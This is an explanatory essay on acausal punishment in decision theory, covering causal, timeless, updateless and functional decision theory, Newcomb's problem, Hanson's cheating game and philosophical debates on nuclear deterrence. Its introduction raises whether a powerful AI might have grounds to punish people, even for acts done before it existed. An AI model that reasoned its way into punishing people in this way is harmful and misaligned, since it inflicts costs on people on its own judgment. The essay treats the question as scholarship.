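# Acausal punishment: why timeless and updateless agents might punish, and whether an AI would

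## What do timeless and updateless decision theory tell an agent to do?

Acausal punishment is harm that one agent imposes on another, at some loss to itself, because a policy of imposing it influences anyone who predicts that policy. The harm itself need not bring about anything the punisher wants. By the time the punisher acts, the conduct that provoked it may be over, with no one watching and no further dealings to come. Any benefit to the punisher came earlier, when the target predicted what the punisher would do and behaved differently as a result. The punishment is called acausal because this benefit depends on it but is not caused by it.

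Acausal punishment is a topic in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. On the standard academic theory, an agent has no reason to give anything up to punish a past harm unless the punishment changes something later. Several newer theories can give it one. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, most discussion of these theories took place on LessWrong, an online forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. They raise the question of whether a powerful AI might have grounds to punish people, even if it bore them no ill will, and even for things they did before it existed. The theories are easiest to learn from cases that don't involve punishment.

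### Causal decision theory

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call CDT the modern academic standard and describe a way to make it exact. The agent represents its situation as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For each option, it cuts the arrows that lead into its act, sets the act to that option, and recomputes everything downstream, leaving the rest unchanged. It then takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' values. Under evidential decision theory, the main academic rival, the agent instead chooses the act it would be gladdest to learn it had performed.

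CDT gives sensible advice about crossing roads and buying insurance, but it can go wrong when someone has predicted what the agent will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if, and only if, she expected the agent to take only that box. The contents are already fixed when the agent chooses whether to take both boxes or only the opaque one.

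A CDT agent takes both boxes. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 and taking one is worth p × $1,000,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. But a good predictor predicts this choice and leaves the opaque box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that when the predictor is 99% accurate, agents who take one box can expect $990,000 and agents who take both can expect $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxers do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

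Parfit's hitchhiker, a case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, raises the same problem. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a lift to the city if it promises to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent would keep the money, because paying would cause nothing except the loss of $1,000. It can foresee this in the desert, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it there. Yudkowsky and Soares treat death as a loss of $1,000,000. If the driver reads honest and dishonest promises equally well, an agent that would pay expects to lose $10,990 (a 99% chance of paying $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying), while an agent that would not pay expects to lose $990,000.

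### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky (2010) argues in *Timeless Decision Theory* that the CDT agent's mistake is to hold the forecast of its act fixed while treating the act itself as free to vary. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision computation wherever that computation runs or someone predicts it.

The agent first updates its beliefs on everything it has observed. It then treats its choice as the output of a computation that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act, and it looks for everything in its model of the world that depends on that output. In Newcomb's problem, this includes the agent's hand reaching for the boxes and the predictor's model of the agent. For each possible output, the agent imagines the world in which the computation returns that output in all these places at once, and works out how good that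 world would be. It returns the output that goes with the best world. In Newcomb's problem the agent takes one box, because the predictor would have foreseen that and probably filled it, whereas the box would probably be empty if the agent took both.

An agent's choice can be linked to a predictor's earlier model of it without affecting the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two to working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows it too, and it would be odd to imagine one calculator getting a different answer while the other stayed the same. They call this link subjunctive dependence. A plainer name is logical dependence, which means that two choices are linked because one agent runs or accurately models the other's reasoning, not because one choice causes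 the other. The prediction can be imperfect; for example, Soares and Fallenstein point out that an AI whose programmers could predict it with 90% accuracy would already be in this kind of situation.

CDT and TDT can recommend different actions even without a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. A CDT agent that assigns probability p to its twin cooperating expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1. A TDT agent recognizes that identical programs must make the same choice, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates.

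Logical dependence is narrower than correlation. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects slightly against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of those who abstain. Among non-carriers, 8% of chewers die, compared with 11% of those who abstain. Chewers die more often overall, but the gene does not model the agent's reasoning, and the agent's decision has no effect on whether it carries the gene. A TDT agent therefore chews the gum, as a CDT agent does.

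The difficult step is updating on observations. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see into the opaque box, so her observations don't rule out any relevant possibility. But the hitchhiker who has reached the city knows that the driver stopped for him. If he updates on the rescue before asking which output is best, his expected-utility calculation leaves out the world in which he dies in the desert, and he loses his reason to pay.

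### Updateless decision theory

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presents the sharpest form of this difficulty. Omega, this literature's usual name for an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. Omega then explains the game to the agent, who had never heard of it, and asks for the $100. The game will not be repeated.

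Once the coin is down, paying is a plain loss of $100. From before the toss it looks quite different. An agent whose rule is to pay can expect

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and an agent whose rule is to refuse gets nothing on either side of the coin. (Omega need not be perfect. If it errs equally often about payers and refusers, paying remains the better rule while it is right more than 50.5% of the time.) A CDT agent refuses when asked, although, as *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference entry, notes, it would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. An agent that updates and then chooses seems bound to refuse as well, since it has seen tails and gives the heads branch no weight. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* is more cautious about TDT and lists its answer as undefined, adding that Yudkowsky argued for paying where the offer recurs.

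Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a way to pay even in the one-off case, and his proposal grew into updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent does not ask which act is best now that the coin has landed. It chooses a policy, meaning a rule that says what the agent does in each situation it might meet, and it scores every policy by its prior beliefs, the ones it held before it observed anything:

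value of a policy = the sum, over all possible worlds, of (prior probability of the world × utility of that world if the agent follows the policy).

The agent then follows the policy with the highest score, whatever it later observes. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the agent as doing this whole calculation before it receives any input. When an input arrives, the agent only has to look up the output that the best policy assigns to it.

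Dai models the world as a computer program that calls the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine. His agent starts with $100. In one branch of the coin toss, the program runs the procedure to determine whether the agent pays. In the other, Omega's prediction routine works out what the same procedure would return. If Omega is reliable, an agent that pays ends with nothing in the first branch and $10,100 in the second, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 in both, so paying is again better by $4,950 on average. The agent counts both branches throughout because its output affects the result in each.

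A UDT agent still uses evidence. A policy can assign different acts to different observations, and the best policy usually does. In Dai's example, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn with five red and five white balls, and the agent states how likely each ball is to be red. The policy that scores best across all the possible orders starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after a red ball, as ordinary updating would. UDT and ordinary updating recommend different acts only where events in one branch depend on what the agent would do in another.

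Dai's first version chose the best output for each input separately, and he later changed it to choose the whole policy at once. The change matters in a simple game where two copies of an agent, in rooms numbered 1 and 2, are rewarded only if one presses a left-hand button and the other a right-hand one. A copy deciding about room 1 alone can't tell which button to press, since the right answer depends on what happens in room 2. An agent choosing a whole policy can choose "left in room 1, right in room 2", which earns the reward.

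The decision now depends heavily on the agent's prior. Commenters under Nesov's post invented a counterpart to Omega called No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only when p is below about 33%. A UDT agent uses the probability each being had at the outset, so it can't rely on one commenter's reply that Omega, having appeared, certainly exists while No-mega is only imagined. That reply depends on updating. The agent still needs some way of estimating those initial probabilities.

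### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the later academic statement of this family of theories. It reached the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020 with Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which describes it as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. When it imagines a different output, it also imagines changes in everything that logically depends on that output.

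Functional decision theory (FDT) treats observations more as UDT does than as TDT does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the agent uses its evidence to identify which output it is now setting, and it still considers the branches that the evidence seems to exclude. The hitchhiker in the city is setting what his decision function returns for the input "I have been rescued". The driver's forecast in the desert depended on that output, so the hitchhiker pays. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they prefer a version in which the agent ranks whole policies, as a UDT agent does. Their paper uses a version that ranks single acts because both versions give the same results in its cases.

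All these theories need a map of what logically depends on what, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply it. Yudkowsky and Soares take the map as given and call working it out from observation perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Most academic decision theorists do not take FDT seriously, according to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives a common reason, which is that taking both boxes can be rational even if people who take only one box end up richer.

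### Acting as if precommitted

Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an act one would otherwise not choose when the time comes. Yudkowsky notes that a CDT agent would precommit to taking one box if it could do so before the predictor examined the agent, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. The agent would need a device to hold it to that commitment later.

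An agent has to give up something to use a commitment device. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which one player, Row, moves first and either trusts the other, Column, or guards against him. Column then cooperates or exploits. If Row trusts, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3 when Column cooperates, but Row gets 1 and Column gets 4 when he exploits. If Row guards, Row gets 3 and Column gets 1 when Column cooperates, and each gets 2 when he exploits. Column gets one point more by exploiting whatever Row does, so Row guards, Column exploits, and both get 2. If Column could give up 0.2 points to make exploiting impossible, Row would trust him and Column would end up with 2.8.

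That payment must change what Column will do, and Row must know that it has. If Column made a resolution that Row could not detect, Row would keep guarding and Column would get 1, his worst result. The same condition applies to every agent described here, because an agent gains nothing from a disposition to pay or cooperate when dealing with people who cannot detect it.

A UDT agent saves the 0.2 when others can read it, because it already follows the policy it would have wanted to bind itself to. As one commenter on Nesov's post put it, "What would you precommit to?" and "What will you do?" are the same question for such an agent. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* reaches the same recommendations from the idea of "cooperating with your past self", without requiring a new theory of choice. A UDT agent also doesn't need to foresee the situation. In counterfactual mugging,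 the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so a CDT agent would have had no chance to sign a contract beforehand, but a UDT agent still pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a CDT agent that could rewrite its own code would stop using CDT for future dilemmas of this kind but keep using it in those already under way, because rewriting itself today cannot affect a prediction that somebody made yesterday. A UDT agent treats both cases the same way. It will carry out a costly policy, such as paying a driver or punishing a cheater, even long after the prediction that made the policy worth having.

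## Why would an agent punish when the harm is already done?

Supporters of updateless decision theory thought it removed every conflict between what a lone agent plans and what the agent later wants to do. In a 2009 LessWrong discussion of the theory, the economist Robin Hanson replied that the familiar conflicts in game theory involve more than one agent, and he offered a small game about punishment as a test.

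Player A moves first and decides whether to cheat player B for some gain. B then decides whether to punish A, which would also leave B worse off. Before the game, B would like to commit to punishing A for cheating. Once A has cheated, B would rather not, because the harm is done and punishing A only adds to B's losses.

Some numbers will help. Suppose A's cheating costs B 10 and punishing A costs B another 3. Suppose also that A gains 5 by cheating but loses 10 if B punishes it, which leaves A 5 worse off than if it had behaved. The game then has these results:

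| | B's policy is to punish cheating | B's policy is to let it go |
|---|---|---|
| A cheats | A −5, B −13 | A +5, B −10 |
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

### Why causal decision theory lets it go

If B follows CDT, it won't punish A after A has cheated, because it would lose 13 by punishing and only 10 by not punishing. A can work this out beforehand, so it expects to gain 5 by cheating and nothing by holding back, and it cheats. Solving a game from the last move back to the first is called backward induction.

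*Updateless Decision Theory* gives a more familiar example. Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small anyway. Under CDT, Alice should let it go, because following through now would only add to her losses. But Bob would not have stolen from her if he had known she would follow through.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player could do better by changing only its own. "A cheats, B lets it go" is one. The outcome B would prefer, "A holds back, B punishes cheating", is another, because A would lose 5 by cheating and B gains nothing by softening a policy that it never has to carry out. Standard game theory discards this second equilibrium by also requiring subgame perfection, which means that each player's policy must be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach.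 B's policy fails this condition at the point where A has just cheated.

Reinhard Selten, the economist who devised subgame perfection, reportedly didn't expect people in a laboratory to behave as it predicts. He encouraged his colleague Werner Güth to run the first experiment on the ultimatum game to show that they wouldn't. In that game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who rejects a small offer gives up money to punish the proposer, much as B would accept a loss to punish A.

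The usual defence of subgame perfection assumes that players can observe each other's moves but not each other's intentions. Suppose B taps a baseball bat and describes what happened to the last person who cheated B. If such threats worked, B would have reason to make them even if it had no intention of hitting anybody, so A learns nothing from them. A knows that B can still do whatever suits it when the time comes.

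B's preferences stay the same throughout the game. Yudkowsky contrasts two reasons for binding oneself in advance. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he expects to want something different when he hears the Sirens, and a mental resolution would be enough if he could keep it. B would bind itself to influence A, so A has to know about the commitment. A defender of CDT can therefore say that B is consistent, because B can influence A's move by committing beforehand but not by deciding afterwards.

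Yudkowsky replies by comparing how well the agents do. If A can predict B's actions equally well whether or not B has committed to them, then an agent that resolves early to punish and one that would simply punish when the time came will do equally well. He argues that if CDT agents need a commitment device to get a result that other agents get without one, the fault is in how CDT agents make decisions.

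### When a policy of punishing pays

Now suppose A can predict, though imperfectly, whether B would punish cheating. Let r be the probability that A's prediction is correct. A cheats exactly when it predicts that B would not punish.

If B's policy is to punish, A reads that policy correctly with probability r and leaves B alone. With probability 1 − r, A misreads the policy and cheats, and B loses 10 from the cheating and 3 from punishing A. B's expected loss is therefore 13(1 − r).

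If B's policy is not to punish, A reads it correctly with probability r and cheats, and B loses 10. With probability 1 − r, A mistakes B for a punisher and doesn't cheat. B's expected loss is 10r.

| Reading accuracy r | Expected loss if B would punish | Expected loss if B would let it go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

Writing h for the harm of being cheated and c for the cost of punishing, the policy of punishing is better when

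(1 − r)(h + c) < rh, which is the same as r > (h + c) / (2h + c).

With h = 10 and c = 3, the break-even accuracy is 13/23, or about 0.57. Another way to write B's advantage from being a punisher is

(2r − 1)h − (1 − r)c.

The first term is the harm B avoids because A cheats punishers less often than it cheats non-punishers. The second is what B expects to lose by punishing an A that cheats anyway. When r is 0.5, A is only guessing, so it cheats punishers as often as non-punishers. The first term is then zero, and B has no motive to punish. When r is 1, the second term is zero, and a policy of punishing protects B completely without B ever having to punish.

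The more B would lose by punishing, the more accurately A must read B for a policy of punishing to be worthwhile. If B would lose as much by punishing as from the original harm, the break-even accuracy would be two thirds. If B would lose ten times as much, it would be about 0.92. No finite loss rules punishment out altogether, because a sufficiently accurate reader would almost never make B carry it out. Uncomfortably, this means that a B that A can read very well could have grounds to adopt a policy of ruinous retaliation over a small loss.

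The calculation assumes A's behaviour, but A has its own reasons to behave this way. Suppose A starts out thinking B is equally likely to be a punisher or a non-punisher. A then expects to gain 5 − 10r by cheating B if it reads B as a punisher, and 5 − 10(1 − r) if it reads B as a non-punisher. When r is above 0.5, the first is negative and the second is positive. A much harsher punishment would change A's rule. If A lost 50 when punished and r were 0.8, A would expect to lose 5 by cheating even someone it had read as a non-punisher. B would then be safe however A read it, and would not need to be a punisher itself.

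A may not be reading B at all, and may cheat whatever B is like. Let q be the probability of this. If r is 0.9 when A does read B, a policy of punishing leaves B better off by an average of 7.7 in that case and worse off by 3 when A doesn't read it. If B can't tell which kind of A it faces, the policy is worth having as long as q is below about 72%, so it can be worth having even if most of the people who might cheat B are unaffected by it.

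Accuracies in this range are plausible. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that people reveal some of their intentions through their faces and manner, since otherwise poker would only involve studying the cards. He reworks Parfit's hitchhiker with a driver who detects lies only 70% of the time. An agent that would pay expects to lose $300,700, while one that would refuse expects to lose $700,000. But the break-even figure is for predicting whether a stranger would go to some trouble to get even over a particular slight, which is harder than spotting a nervous liar.

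The hitchhiker and the punisher also follow through in different circumstances. The hitchhiker pays after the driver has read him correctly and rescued him, so the better the driver is at reading people, the more often an honest hitchhiker pays. B punishes only when A has misread B or never considered it, so any punishment B carries out means the policy failed on that occasion.

### Acausal and ordinary deterrence

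CDT agents punish people when doing so changes what happens next. If B loses 3 units of utility by punishing A, and the next person might do B 10 units of harm, punishing is worthwhile on causal grounds if it lowers the chance of that harm by more than 30 percentage points. With ten such people to come, a reduction of more than 3 points each is enough. This is ordinary deterrence, and it works through reputation, because others see or hear that B punished A and expect the same treatment.

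Reputation doesn't give B a motive to punish in Hanson's game, which has only two moves and nothing afterwards. A classical game theorist would say that if reputation matters, the later encounters should be included in the game. Even in a longer game, the reputational motive can disappear if everyone knows which encounter is the last. B won't punish in that encounter because there are no later ones to influence. It then has no reason to punish in the one before, since doing so can't affect the last, and so on back to the start.

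Topper describes the other kind of motive as an "instantaneous reputational cost". In classical game theory, what an agent does in this round can affect its reputation only in later rounds. If others can partly read the agent's intentions, what it is going to do also affects how they treat it in this round. In his hitchhiker example, the driver in the desert distrusts an agent that would go back on its word in town.

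B can have either motive without the other. Suppose that nobody will ever learn whether B punished A, and that B will never deal with anyone again. Ordinary deterrence then gives B no reason to punish. The acausal reason remains, because it depends on the prediction A made before moving. Now suppose instead that A can tell nothing about B's character, so r is 0.5, but a crowd is watching. The acausal reason disappears, while the ordinary one may be especially strong.

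A staged punishment deters onlookers as well as a real one if they believe it, but whether B can fool A depends on what A bases its prediction on. If A relies on B's words, B does best to threaten punishment and then not carry it out. B has an acausal reason to punish only to the extent that A can distinguish an agent that would follow through from one that merely says it would.

Most real punishments would involve both motives, and the formula covers these cases if c is B's net loss from punishing. If punishing A also prevents later losses worth 2, c falls from 3 to 1 and the break-even accuracy falls from 0.57 to 0.52. If it prevents later losses worth more than 3, a CDT agent would punish too, so B doesn't need an acausal reason.

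### What B learns when A cheats

TDT and UDT both let an agent take account of A's prediction, but they treat the news that A has cheated differently.

At an accuracy of 0.9, a UDT agent chose a policy with an expected loss of 1.3 over one with an expected loss of 9, having already accounted for the possibility that A would cheat anyway. If A does cheat, the agent has no new reason to reconsider, so it punishes A. *Updateless Decision Theory* justifies Alice's threat similarly. If people like Bob rarely steal from people who follow through, she rarely suffers the loss from punishing, and the policy is worth it overall.

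A TDT agent updates on what it observes before it decides, and Yudkowsky conceded in the exchange with Hanson that TDT has difficulty with this game. He thought a TDT agent could still pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, by reasoning that it wouldn't have got the ride if it weren't going to pay. Even if updating on the rescue undermines that reasoning, the rescue still fits the agent's belief that the driver read it correctly, and the agent has something to lose in the world where it refuses.

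B has neither advantage. It expected A not to cheat a punisher, so A's cheating is evidence that A's choice never depended on B's. Suppose B thought of itself as a punisher and saw a 20% chance that A would cheat regardless and an 80% chance that A was a reader with r at 0.9. The overall chance of A cheating was then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, so once A has cheated, B should put the chance that A wasn't reading it at 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. If r had been 0.99, the figure would be about 96%. The more accurate readers are, the more strongly cheating suggests that A wasn't one.

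Even if A was reading B and made a mistake, the TDT agent can't justify punishing by reasoning that A would have cheated it otherwise, because A has already cheated it. Given that, B ends up at −13 if it punishes and −10 if it doesn't.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that TDT is guaranteed to do best only when an agent's payoff depends on the decision it makes in the situation it is actually in. B's payoff also depends on what it would have done in situations that may never arise. A decides whether to cheat based on how it thinks B would respond, and if all goes well, A never cheats. UDT handles this because it evaluates the whole policy at once.

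A perfect predictor causes trouble even for UDT. Suppose B believes it is a punisher and is certain that A predicts it without error and cheats only non-punishers. If A then cheats B, B observes something that is logically impossible given its beliefs, and it isn't clear what it should conclude. It might infer that it isn't a punisher after all, or that it was wrong about A. Yudkowsky first said that a UDT agent would punish A regardless, but then had second thoughts for this reason.

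Yudkowsky suggested a possible solution. To decide whether to cheat, A has to consider how B would respond, which means modeling a B that has just seen A cheat. B can't rule out that it is the B in A's model. If it is, its response still helps determine whether A really cheats. On this view, B should reason from A's uncertainty while A is deciding, even if B could prove that A will never cheat. Yudkowsky thought the issue was complicated and didn't work out the details.

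Others in the discussion thought B should never be that certain. If A might cheat a punisher, a B with a policy of punishing should expect to carry it out now and then. At an accuracy of 0.99, a punisher will be cheated about once in a hundred games, and B can account for this when it chooses its policy. This answer works well when A makes mistakes, but it is less satisfying when A could have cheated only by running a different program from the one B thought it was running, because B then needs beliefs about which programs A might be running before it can evaluate any policy.

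As a UDT agent, B could also adopt a policy that depends on what it learns about A, such as "punish cheaters, except those that turn out to be incapable of reading me". If B could identify these cheaters reliably, it would avoid losing 3 each time without weakening deterrence. However, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that an updateless agent may refuse to let its acts depend on later information if others would exploit this. If A knows that B excuses agents B can't influence, A has a reason to look like such an agent or become one.

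### Two equilibria

Dai raised this last possibility when he answered Hanson. He agreed that if A can accurately predict B, B should reason that deciding to punish makes it less likely that A would have cheated. But A can reason the same way and decide to cheat no matter what it predicts about B, expecting B to foresee this and see that punishing would be pointless. Against an A like that, B loses 10 if it doesn't punish and 13 if it does, so not punishing is the better policy.

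The numerical example left this out. It assumed an A that looks at B's policy and responds to it, which in effect lets B choose first even though A makes the first move. A CDT agent in A's position would behave like this if it could read B, since it would treat B's policy as a fact about the world. A UDT agent in A's position might not, since it would also consider how B responds to A's policy. Then each player is trying to be the one that the other adapts to. (When A would be right to refuse to adapt is a further question.)

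Dai initially said that UDT increased the number of equilibria by turning a game in which players take turns into one in which they choose policies simultaneously. Another participant pointed out that conventional game theory has the same two equilibria, "never cheat, always punish" and "always cheat, never punish", but subgame perfection eliminates the first. Dai accepted this and restated the problem as being that backward induction no longer seems a reasonable way to narrow down the possibilities if agents use UDT, and nobody knew what should replace it.

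The peaceful equilibrium has many versions, because B doesn't have to punish every time. With the payoffs in the table, if B punishes cheating with probability x, A expects 5 − 10x from cheating, so it has no reason to cheat as long as x is at least a half. A participant in the discussion suggested that the players might bargain and settle on some chance that A cheats and some chance that B lets it go, with each player's randomized policy serving as its offer to the other. But the theory still doesn't determine which bargain they should reach.

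B loses nothing in one equilibrium and 10 in the other, and two agents that both follow UDT could end up in either. In the same discussion, supporters of UDT said they lacked a theory of logical uncertainty, which would explain how confident an agent should be about facts that follow from what it knows but that it hasn't worked out. Such a theory might show how strongly A's and B's choices of policy depend on each other. Even then, two agents could model each other perfectly and still each prefer that the other give way.

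Topper ran simulations in which agents that do better leave more copies of themselves, and agents following FDT did well. One simulation started with 3,000 agents, half using CDT and half using FDT, and gave them a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The larger prize was 10,000, the smaller was 1,000, and the predictor was right 99% of the time. FDT agents leave the smaller prize behind even when they can see that both boxes are full, yet they took over so quickly that the population after 200 generations was the same even if all the agents had started with CDT. When the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy were chosen at random, FDT agents quickly took over in three of six runs. The least accurate predictor in those three runs was right about 69% of the time.

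This is decent evidence that a disposition to make a sacrifice can spread if others can detect and reward it. But the simulations don't include a punishment game, and their predictor follows a fixed rule, has no interests of its own and never learns to hold out for something better. In the cheating game, A would be under selection too.

Suppose A can't read individuals but knows what share of the population would punish. With the payoffs in the table, cheating is worthwhile if fewer than half would punish, but not otherwise. If most would punish, nobody cheats, so punishers lose nothing. Everybody cheats when few would punish, and punishers gradually die out because each loses 13 while each non-punisher loses 10. Both situations can persist, and the starting share of punishers determines which one a population ends up in.

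## Is it rational to carry out a punishment that can no longer help?

In Hanson's game, a UDT agent that has just been cheated gives up another 3 to punish the cheater and gets nothing back. The case for calling this rational has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If A can predict B well enough, B's best policy is to punish cheating.
2. A rational agent acts on its best policy.
3. So if A cheats anyway, it is rational for B to punish A, even though B only loses by it.

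Supporters of CDT can agree that the policy is best, since that is a matter of arithmetic, and that B should bind itself to the policy beforehand if it can. But they deny that a policy worth adopting must still be worth carrying out once it has failed to deter. Philosophers were arguing about this long before anyone proposed UDT, because nuclear deterrence seemed to depend on it.

### Threatening nuclear retaliation

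*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't rely on a bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose it. If the attack came, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. The nation knows that it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

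Suppose the attack and the retaliation would each do harm H. If the intention to retaliate cuts the chance of an attack from 20% to 2%, expected harm falls from 0.2H to 0.04H, even counting the retaliation. The intention is worth forming whenever it cuts the chance of attack by more than half. But once an attack has happened, retaliating doubles the harm.

Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts a principle he finds, at least implicitly, in Aquinas, Kant and many others, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle works in ordinary cases because people's intentions usually come from wanting to do something or wanting its results. An intention to retaliate is unusual because it affects other people before anyone acts on it, and if it deters them, nobody acts on it. A nation's leaders can intend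 to retaliate without wanting to.

A rational and morally good leader may have trouble forming the intention to retaliate, though, because she knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to do it. She could force herself to pledge retaliation, but Kavka doubts that this would give her a rational intention, because her disposition to retaliate wouldn't come from her view of the reasons for retaliating. His later "toxin puzzle" raises the same difficulty without the moral stakes. Someone offers you a fortune if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You get the money for the intention alone, so tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, and knowing this makes it hard to form the intention.

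Kavka's leader would have to change herself, perhaps through re-education, into someone who cares more about retribution than about innocent lives. Strategists had already discussed handing control of the weapons to a vengeful person or an automatic machine. Kavka pointed out that a leader's own future self could serve the same purpose, and thought it could be right for a leader to corrupt herself for this reason. By the same reasoning, a leader who was already vengeful enough to retaliate could be wrong to reform.

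The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational agent could form the intention without any such change, because carrying it out would also be rational. According to MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier starts from cases where an agent does best by intending an act but not by performing it. Gauthier infers that the intention is rational because having it serves the agent's aims, and that the act is rational because the intention was. His 1984 paper on deterrence therefore provides the step from policy to act that B depends on.

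Gauthier claimed that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy "cannot consistently reject the actions" it requires. David Lewis rejected this claim in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He argued that forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts at different times, so it can be right to form the intention even if retaliating would be wrong. If deterrence fails, forming the intention may cause the wrongful retaliation. Lewis applied this argument both to morality and to an agent's pursuit of its own ends.

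Lewis also considered a way to rescue Gauthier's view. To form a real intention to retaliate, you may have to give yourself a desire that would move you to do it, and retaliating would then satisfy that desire. Lewis replied that if the new desire clashes with everything else you want, retaliation is rational only in a minimal sense. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon raises the possibility that no fully rational agent could have senseless revenge as an end.

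UDT doesn't fit Lewis's picture of two separate acts very well. A UDT agent's policy of punishing is what its decision procedure would return on learning that A had cheated. If A predicts B by modeling that procedure accurately, B can't punish in A's model and then forgive in reality. Lewis could answer that A has finished modeling B by the time B has to decide, so nothing B does now will change A's prediction. But a UDT agent asks which output of its procedure is best, while Lewis asks which act is best now. Gauthier's claim that the act is rational because the intention was doesn't explain why B should prefer the UDT agent's question.

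Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example that makes the inheritance claim hard to accept as a general rule. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber gains nothing by making them. Taking the drug is rational, but what he says and does under its influence is still irrational. The example shows that an agent can have good reason to acquire a disposition even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational. It leaves open whether there are other dispositions, perhaps ones an agent keeps while thinking clearly, for which the acts would be rational too.

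### Gauthier's retreat

Gauthier later changed his mind about threats but still defended promises. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) retells David Hume's story of two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help only if he expects help in return, and he is a good judge of sincerity. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour or his own reputation. Once the neighbour has helped him, returning the help will only leave him worse off.

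Suppose getting help is worth 5 to the farmer and giving it is worth −2. He gains 0 if he harvests alone, 3 if each helps the other, and 5 if he takes the help and leaves for Florida. But he can't choose that last plan while sincerely assuring the other farmer that he'll help, because being sincere means intending to help. The best plan he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it.

Gauthier considers an objector who wants the farmer to value keeping his word when he gives it, but to give more weight to his own convenience once the harvest is in. If the farmer can foresee that change, he can't sincerely give his word. Gauthier also rejects the idea that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do. Being rational doesn't prevent the farmer from helping the way a broken arm would. Gauthier thinks the farmer should reconsider his ideas about what he has reason to do if they leave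 him worse off by his own standards.

Most of this argument could also apply to threats, since B can't sincerely threaten to punish if it knows that it won't follow through. But MacIntosh notes in a later comparison of Gauthier's two theories that the 1984 theory approves of carrying out both assurances and deterrent threats, while the 1994 theory approves only of keeping assurances.

The two cases differ in whether the agent ends up better off than if it had never made the plan. The farmer who keeps his word gains 3, and would have gained nothing without the assurance. A punisher whose threat has failed loses 13 by following through, and would have lost at most 10 if it had never adopted the policy. Gauthier's later theory requires a plan to pass this test when the time comes to act. Parfit's hitchhiker passes, since he is alive and only $1,000 poorer, but B doesn't. TDT separates the hitchhiker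 from B in much the same way.

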